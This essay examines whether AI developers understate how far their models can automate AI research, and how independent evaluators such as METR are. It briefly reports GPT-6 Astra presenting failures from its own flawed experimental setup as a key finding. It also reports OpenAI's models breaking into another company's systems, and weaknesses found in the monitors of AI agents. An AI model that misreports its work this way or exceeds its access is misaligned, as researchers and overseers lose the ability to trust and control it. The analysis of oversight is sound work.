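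METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, by an unknown amount. This weakens an argument METR made in November 2025, when it cited an earlier result showing that AI slowed programmers down as a reason to expect less of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in real work. Outside evaluators can also rely on a reassuring result for too long.

### Twelve times as fast?

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, putting their personal speedup from internal models at about 12-fold, according to Cotra. METR has good reason to treat such answers as very loose evidence, because it found programmers' estimates of their own speedups "quite unreliable".

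Another reason to doubt the 12-fold figure is that it can be literally true only if AI speeds up almost everything the researchers do. If just a tenth of the job, such as meetings or waiting for experiments, gets no faster, the whole job can speed up at most tenfold. More likely, many researchers were thinking of the parts of their work where AI helps most, or counting extra work they would not have bothered to do without AI.

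If the people polled overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in the trial, the true figure would be about eightfold, which is still enough to double the pace of progress in some versions of Cotra's model. This is only an illustration, because the factor might be quite different for people using agents in 2026. But it shows that a reader can distrust the polls a good deal and still accept that Anthropic's research has sped up.

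Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR suspected that its staff had its earlier findings in mind. They may have been better calibrated than the other groups, or they may have overcorrected.

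Outsiders had doubted Anthropic's numbers before. A forum thread started by wunan discussed a system card in which the median respondent in a group of heavy users reported that AI had doubled their productivity. One commenter wrote, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited METR's trial. The thread also included a complaint that Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. These criticisms are compatible, because a company's productivity figures can be too high while its argument for safety is too weak.

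The trial also complicates METR's objection to the February staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which was that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The programmers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed. If Anthropic's staff made the same kind of mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6, and the company's conclusion that the model could not replace a junior researcher was more likely to be right than the survey suggested. However, the trial tested only how well people estimate their own speed, which is a different task from judging whether a model could do a colleague's job.

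### Work that needs judgment

Hong reported that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch applied that standard in an earlier round in October, when it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results against the same criteria it would apply to a person, with 100% meaning Epoch would be content to hand over the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

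Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against treating two-thirds of the criteria met as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who did not check the setup could have been badly misled.

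Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the test informative, but models are always tested on tasks they have not yet mastered. The finding that "none met the standard" therefore partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks.

METR found a similar weakness when it added open-ended work to its tests. In the November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want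 to use. The models are improving at this work too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Claude Mythos 5 had shown the same unevenness in June, when METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results, but thought it probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

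These findings matter for the question of leniency because OpenAI describes its own models in much the same way. In November it reported that they did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Epoch and METR found the same kind of weakness on tasks that OpenAI did not choose, which makes it less plausible that OpenAI exaggerated these failures to make its models look safe.

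In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to challenge outside forecasts. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside the two companies with extrapolations from METR's chart. One extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' figures were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

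A horizon of 12 minutes is hard to reconcile with agents that complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. In METR's tests of GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon, whereas here it would be at least ten times as long. This may be because agents fail some real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information. If one task in five were impossible for any agent, the success rate could never exceed 80%, and a model that completed every other task would still have almost no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. The gap between real work and benchmarks probably exists, but a ratio of 133 may greatly overstate it.

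Outsiders also disagree with each other. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the design of METR's benchmark is inadequate for the way people use it. Others see more capability than the developer reported. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and put it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers", although OpenAI had rated the model below the level of a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Epoch rejected the same model as an employee. Both verdicts can be right, because Mollick's definition leaves out most actual jobs. But a critic can easily find an outsider whose view makes a company look lenient or alarmist.

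### Forecasts that were too low

Outsiders also underestimated how much AI progress would speed up in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research analyst who had criticized Anthropic's evaluations, expected it to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either. Anthropic published a higher estimate, at least 1.5, in the system card for Opus 5.5 in September. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

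Greenblatt's range is possible, since some of METR's alternative analyses go as low as 1.1. A fairer comparison would also leave out any acceleration that AI did not cause. Based on METR's central figure of 2 and its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the pace to 1.8, which is still well above 1.3.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, was also surprised. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". He also thought a doubled pace ruled out the strongest version of a theory, popular with some economists, that faster researchers achieve little because they run short of computing power for experiments. Outsiders who held that theory would have expected little acceleration however well the models did on tests. Their low forecasts came from their view of how research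 works, not from wanting the models to look safe.

A weakness of this evidence is that Davidson and others were partly trusting METR's judgment, because Anthropic had redacted the most informative parts of the report that changed their minds. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and thinks the data OpenAI and Google have published point to much slower progress. Anthropic may really be ahead of the other two, or it may look that way because outsiders can check less of its evidence.

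Some outsiders expect at least as much as the companies do. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is slightly earlier than OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, though the two companies may not be moving at the same pace.

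Anthropic's estimate that its work had accelerated by a factor of at least 1.5 was closer to METR's later figure than Greenblatt's range was, and the company published it in a safety document. Both facts are evidence that Anthropic was not simply being lenient. But Anthropic could see internal models that outsiders could not. The estimate also did not commit the company to any action, because its threshold requires a doubling. A company could estimate its acceleration well and still be reluctant to admit that it has crossed a threshold.

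### Different messages for different readers

A company has ordinary commercial reasons to emphasize different things to different audiences. Customers want to know what a model can do for them, and investors want to know how fast the product is improving. The findings in a risk report determine whether the company must add expensive safeguards or slow down, so the company benefits if readers of that report notice what the model can't do.

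Some of the contrast is innocent, because the documents have different purposes. An advertisement needs only examples of success, but a single important weakness can disprove a claim that a model can automate a whole job. In OpenAI's debugging test, GPT-6 Astra solved about 78% of research bugs that take experienced researchers hours or days to fix. A salesperson could say that it fixes most of these bugs and a safety team could say that it leaves about a fifth unsolved, and both would be telling the truth.

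The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September comes closest to a direct comparison. In its announcement, OpenAI told customers that the model could analyze scientific data, build websites and help them "autonomously install and test software". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. In the model's system card, OpenAI rated it below High for self-improvement.

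The product claims are compatible with that rating, since a model can do all these things and still be a poor substitute for an experienced engineer. Brockman's remark is harder to reconcile with it. If he meant AGI in Mollick's sense, we would expect the model to match a mid-career engineer as an assistant. But people use the term in many ways, and an executive's enthusiasm on launch day is weak evidence of what the company's safety committee believed.

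Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar remark on a podcast on July 25: "We are now, like, in the singularity." An outside researcher disagreed in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). A month before the podcast, OpenAI had ruled that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. The singularity usually means runaway technological progress, which should require more than a good assistant for each researcher. Taken literally, Altman's remark is therefore hard to reconcile with the ruling, but it is too loose to count as a claim about any particular model.

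OpenAI has also published good and bad news together, which counts against a simple double standard. In September, OpenAI announced its automated research intern and wrote in the same post that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist was warning about the risks and hoping for a slowdown at the same time. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the next day published its agents' failures on real work. A company that only wanted to make its models look harmless, or only wanted to sell them, would have had little reason to publish both.

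### Evidence of a double standard

To show that a company exaggerates a model's abilities to customers and understates them in its risk reports, a critic would need two contradictory statements, made at about the same time, about the same model, ability and standard. For example, a company might tell business customers that its model can do a mid-career engineer's job without supervision, and write in that month's system card that the model falls short of a mid-career engineer. The launch of GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet this test, because OpenAI's product claims were more modest and Brockman's remark was too vague.

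Test conditions could reveal a subtler double standard even when a company's statements don't contradict each other. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If a company gave its models more time, more attempts or better tools in the tests it advertised than in safety tests of the same skill, the safety scores would understate the models' ability, even if both sets of scores were accurate. An outsider could check this by rerunning the safety tests under the advertised conditions. A large rise in the scores would show that the company had failed to bring out the model's full ability, but not that it did so on purpose.

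Internal plans would be more revealing than either kind of public document, because a company suffers if it bases its plans on a misjudgment of its own models. Suppose its managers stop hiring junior engineers because they expect the next model to do the work, while the risk report says such a model is still far off. Or suppose the company sets its computing budget on the assumption that AI will double the pace of research. If the managers and the safety team had the same evidence at the time, the risk report would be the more lenient reading. But the plans and the report would not contradict each other if the managers were planning for a future model and the report covered only current ones.

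If Anthropic used the 12-fold staff polls to impress investors but left them out of its next Risk Report, that would be selective disclosure, even if the polls are unreliable. It could avoid the charge by reporting them both to investors and in the report, with the same caveats.

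## How independent are the outside evaluators?

METR, the source of nearly every outside verdict on automated research, takes no money from AI companies. But it needs their permission to study their unreleased models and internal data, and some critics suspect that this makes METR too gentle. Others suspect that it is too harsh, because it exists to warn of AI risk and depends on donors who may share that concern.

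An evaluator's bias towards either the developer or alarm would distort a comparison with the developer. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer puts the chance at 10%, a gap of 30 points. An evaluator who leaned towards the developer might say 20%, which would make the gap look like 10 points, while one who leaned towards alarm might say 70%, which would make it look like 60.

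### The terms of METR's reviews

According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for this work. But companies give it access and free tokens, the units they bill for model use. Since payment hardly varies across METR's reviews of Anthropic, the important differences are in who controlled the evidence and the text.

Anthropic had the power to veto the review METR published in May, which accepted the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but not the argument for it. Much of the private evidence came from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material carried over from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence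 had influenced its conclusions.

Anthropic let METR publish that the company's evidence was inadequate and that it had miscounted a survey answer, so it did not use the veto to suppress serious criticism. But even an unused veto gives a reviewer a reason to soften its wording, and the public might never hear of a review that the company blocked.

Developers also summarize METR's findings in their own documents. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the effect on its research was in line with current trends, and that METR's tests "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic's wording could mean that the findings strongly support the assessment, or that the tests were too weak to contradict it.

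The October review covered a different part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could find a bad argument in it but had little chance of noticing a result that Anthropic had left out.

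In the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and redact non-public information. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa reports that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

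METR's staff time was also limited. Bot Mutiny puts it at two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. Anthropic employs thousands of people, so METR probably depended partly on the company's researchers to tell it where to look.

| Work by METR (2026) | Payment | Who chose the private evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
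|---|---|---|---|---|
| May review of the case on automated research | None | Mostly Anthropic, partly in answer to METR's questions | Veto | Where private evidence affected its conclusions |
| October review on misalignment | None | Anthropic, through its internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction | The veto, and that Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November assessment of acceleration | None, but free tokens | METR made requests, and Anthropic could decline them | Redaction of non-public information | That Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

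METR gained control over its conclusions between May and November, but readers became much less able to check them. In May, anyone could follow METR's objections to the staff survey. In November, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

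Anthropic left some embarrassing material unredacted. The public learned that the company had privately thought a doubling plausible, which was more awkward than most technical details of training would have been. But outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted evidence as a whole would make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier work. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

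### Reasons to suspect leniency

Access probably gives a company more influence over METR than money does. METR's *Updates* record funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably buy at least some of the tokens it now gets free. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR's staff must know that Anthropic can remove them if they are too difficult.

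Gyges, who thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check, also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The least certain part of Gyges's case concerns METR's donors. METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the parties always expected Coefficient's money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

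METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. These policies rule out the most direct payments, but they cannot remove friendships with company staff or METR's need for future access to the companies' models.

People also move between developers and outside evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. She also reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at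 AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

Other evaluators set different limits on funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now one of the groups assessing OpenAI from the inside. If the donors from Anthropic still own shares in the company, they would benefit financially from a harsh verdict on OpenAI. An evaluator's financial ties to the industry therefore need not favor the company under review.

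All of this gives evaluators motives for leniency, but it is not evidence that they have acted on them. The strongest hint of leniency is that METR accepted Anthropic's low estimate of risk in all four of its reviews on sabotage and automated research, but it would have done the same if the estimates were right. METR has also used its access to find faults, including previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

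We could learn more by comparing METR's verdicts on one company's models with and without that company's cooperation, but METR's list of evaluation reports doesn't allow this. Of its 15 entries, the 12 on OpenAI and Anthropic models were all done in partnership with the developer, and the three done without company involvement covered models from Chinese developers.

### Reasons to suspect severity

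METR wants its evidence to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it considers human loss of control over AI a real possibility. A donor who thought this risk far-fetched would have little reason to support it. METR therefore has a financial motive to find danger, even if nobody tells it what to write.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". He argues that money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much work on AI risk, helped build many of the twelve evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum. He also criticizes their close ties to industry. The two complaints are compatible because people from the movement also work at AI companies. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient toward a company where its staff have friends.

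The available evidence fits rather poorly with the idea that outside evaluators read signs of AI autonomy too severely. METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and its team did not expect the acceleration it measured in 2026. In November, METR called a threshold crossing "plausible", though a group intent on raising the alarm could have called it likely.

METR tends to criticize a developer's argument while accepting its conclusion. It may do this to serve its mission while keeping its access, or it may be judging fairly and have received weak arguments for true conclusions. We can't tell which from its reviews alone.

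Outside evaluators are not independent of one another, so agreement among them is not conclusive either. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders. METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 while he was at Redwood Research. If METR, the institute and Greenblatt all reached the same conclusion, a shared outlook might explain part of the agreement.

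### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then did the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator gets employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the company's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this access lets outsiders study how a company uses its own models, which they cannot learn by testing a model from outside.

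The first attempts were small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither project included an assessment of whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

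Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as additional evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether material belongs in those categories.

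Anthropic's power to remove material could matter a great deal for evidence of acceleration. A figure showing how much faster a company's research is going might be both commercially sensitive and the best evidence that the company has crossed its threshold. Anthropic would have a legitimate reason to remove such a figure but also a self-interested one, and nobody outside the company could tell which had led to the removal.

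Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot opt out of their supervision. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, that outside evaluation usually happens because a company invites it or pays for it, and that the company controls the terms in both cases.

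METR published its approach to these engagements in October. It proposes to study three things at each company: how internal models misbehave, whether they could do serious harm without being detected, and how much they speed up research. The third is directly relevant to the thresholds for automated research. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. An evaluator who followed only their list could spend a year inside a company without judging whether its models had reached such a threshold.

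Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that this would let other scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to choose overly friendly ones. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, because a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could. METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short.

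### Proposals for stricter standards

Charnock and colleagues propose letting a company redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would also say whether any redacted information mattered to the conclusions, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and be able to take unresolved concerns to the company's board. A company that refused a request for information would have to explain why. METR's November terms already included some of these provisions, such as the right to disclose redactions, but Anthropic still removed most of the best evidence.

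Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. They also propose disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a public-interest body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A waiting period would presumably have stopped the person METR hired from Anthropic from reviewing that company for a while.

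The evaluators have also written standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires members to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That last objection is hard to answer with any disclosure rule, because every evaluator that relies on invitations has the same hope and everyone already knows it.

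Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or SaferAI, some of which might do the audits it recommends. These groups would gain work if audits were required and lose some of it if the rules excluded people with close ties to AI companies, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out. They also think lawmakers should decide which risks require intervention, leaving evaluators to check systems against criteria they did not choose. The evaluator would then no longer depend on the company's money, and its own fears about AI would have less influence over what counted as dangerous. But someone would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and most of the disagreement over automated research is about how to interpret it.

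Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but lets them choose the auditor. California has created a way for evaluators to earn official recognition, but does not require developers to use them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

### Disagreement among Anthropic's own staff

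A company's published conclusion can also leave out disagreement among the employees who know its models best. These employees can see unreleased models without an invitation, so their doubts deserve weight even when an outside evaluator has accepted the company's position. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the company's speedup was due to AI, and METR's team was not unanimous about the size of the speedup. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so some of Anthropic's leaders may be closer to METR on this subject than to some of their colleagues.

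## What would a fair test of systematic bias need?

When a developer and an evaluator disagree in public, they may differ in how well they can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, in how readily they say it has when they are unsure, or both. A fair test has to measure these separately. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which applies whenever someone must answer yes or no on uncertain evidence.

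### Accuracy and readiness to raise the alarm

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a disease that 1% of people have. A doctor could be right 99% of the time by telling every patient they are healthy, or catch every case by telling every patient they are ill, without showing any ability to diagnose the disease. Similarly, a developer that always concluded that its models had crossed no threshold could have a good record just because few models had crossed one.

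Let *H* be the share of real crossings for which a reader raises the alarm, and let *F* be the share of models below the threshold for which the reader raises it anyway. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. Two formulas then give the reader's sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*:

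*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

A higher *d′* means the reader is better at telling the two kinds of model apart, and a positive *c* means the reader leans towards "no". *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience study, applies the same formulas to people's reports of whether they perceived a stimulus.

Suppose a slow reader catches 50% of crossings and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other models. Since *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, the slow reader's *d′* is 1.28 and *c* is 0.64. A quick reader catches 80% of crossings but raises a false alarm for 34% of the other models. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.34) is −0.41, the quick reader's *d′* is 1.25 and *c* is −0.21.

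| Reader | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Missed crossings per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 50 | 10 |
| Quick | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.25 | −0.21 | 20 | 34 |

The two readers are about equally accurate, but the slow reader needs stronger evidence before concluding that a model has crossed, so its rule-outs are less reliable. If 30% of the models under review have really crossed, a model still has a 19% chance of having crossed after the slow reader rules it out, compared with 11% after the quick reader does. Thompson (2023) similarly found, in a model of forensic evidence, that small shifts in an examiner's decision threshold could greatly change how much the examiner's conclusions were worth as evidence.

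A positive *c* does not by itself show that a reader is biased. The slow reader may think crossings less likely than the evidence suggests, or may judge the chances correctly and demand more proof. If half of all models had crossed and both readers judged the chances correctly, the slow reader would raise the alarm only when the probability of a crossing was above about 69%, and the quick reader when it was above about 43%. If only one model in five had crossed, the same values of *c* would correspond to cut-offs of about 36% and 16%. Whether 36% is too high depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, which signal detection theory can't determine.

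### The missing true answers

Calculating *H* or *F* requires knowing which models really crossed the threshold. Forensic researchers can run experiments with cases whose answers they already know. Robson and colleagues showed 24 pairs of fingerprints to each of 44 examiners and 44 novices, and knew whether each pair came from the same finger. The examiners correctly classified 77% of the matching pairs and 88% of the non-matching pairs, while the novices correctly classified 70% and 48%. These figures give the examiners a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of 0.2, compared with 0.5 and −0.3 for the novices. The examiners were much more accurate and also less willing to declare a match.

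Automated AI research has no such answer key. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, but no outsider has confirmed this. METR called it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold. The measurements are also least reliable for the most capable models. According to The Decoder, METR considers its time horizons above 16 hours unstable. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on what the company expects and finds plausible. Later measurements could show whether progress had doubled, but not whether it had been reasonable for Anthropic to expect that.

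Even with an answer key, we could learn little from a handful of crossings. If five real crossings were found and a company had flagged two of them, its hit rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. The formulas also fail for a company that has never raised a false alarm, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly, but with so few cases the result would depend heavily on the size of the adjustment.

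A fair test has to look at the direction of disagreements between developers and evaluators, not just how often they disagree, because honest error alone can produce many disagreements. In *When Forensic Examiners Disagree*, Mossman (2013) simulated 20,000 pairs of evaluations of whether a defendant was fit to stand trial, using examiners with an accuracy equivalent to a *d′* of 1.81. He found that honest error would often explain much of the disagreement between them. At that accuracy, an examiner with no lean either way is right about 82% of the time. If two such examiners make their mistakes independently, they disagree in about 30% of cases. A developer and an evaluator with the same accuracy could therefore disagree about three models in ten without any bias.

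### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Psychologists hired by one side in an American court case tend to give opinions that favor that side. The lawyers may have influenced them, or may have hired psychologists who already agreed with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that studies of real cases cannot identify the cause, because they are not true experiments. Comparisons of AI companies with METR have the same weakness, since people who choose to work at an AI company may have been less worried about AI before they joined.

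Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem by assigning the sides themselves. They offered free training to 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, and 108 of them returned about three weeks later for what they thought was paid consulting. A lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. They all then scored the same three sex offenders for psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Only four guessed that the job was not real, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

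On the psychopathy checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, which normal error would produce in fewer than 3%. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, large enough that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time.

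The effect was weaker on the other instrument, which is more structured and needs less subjective judgment, according to a Palo Alto University article on training. If AI evaluation is similar, bias should be larger in verdicts based on staff surveys and qualitative impressions than in those that compare a score with a pass mark. This prediction matters because developers rely more on surveys and impressions now that their tests have become saturated.

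Not every expert in the experiment showed bias. Participants who later received their scores tended to think other kinds of expert were vulnerable to it. Older experts blamed younger ones, and public employees blamed private practitioners. So asking a company's safety staff whether they feel pressure to reassure is unlikely to reveal much.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. About half of the 473 plants in the study kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements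 without warning. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings also earned more.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

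The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their emissions. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would have achieved alone.

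Gujarat already had rules against weak auditing. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate if they cheated. These rules did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Illinois will likewise let AI developers choose their own auditors from 2028. That is a reason to check a random sample of the Illinois audits, though they will not necessarily be as bad.

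Researchers could also check whether developers' estimates cluster just below their thresholds. Anthropic's private estimate in August was slightly under a doubling, but a single near miss doesn't prove bias. If many developers' estimates fell just below their thresholds and later measurements were more spread out, the pattern would look much more like the one in Gujarat.

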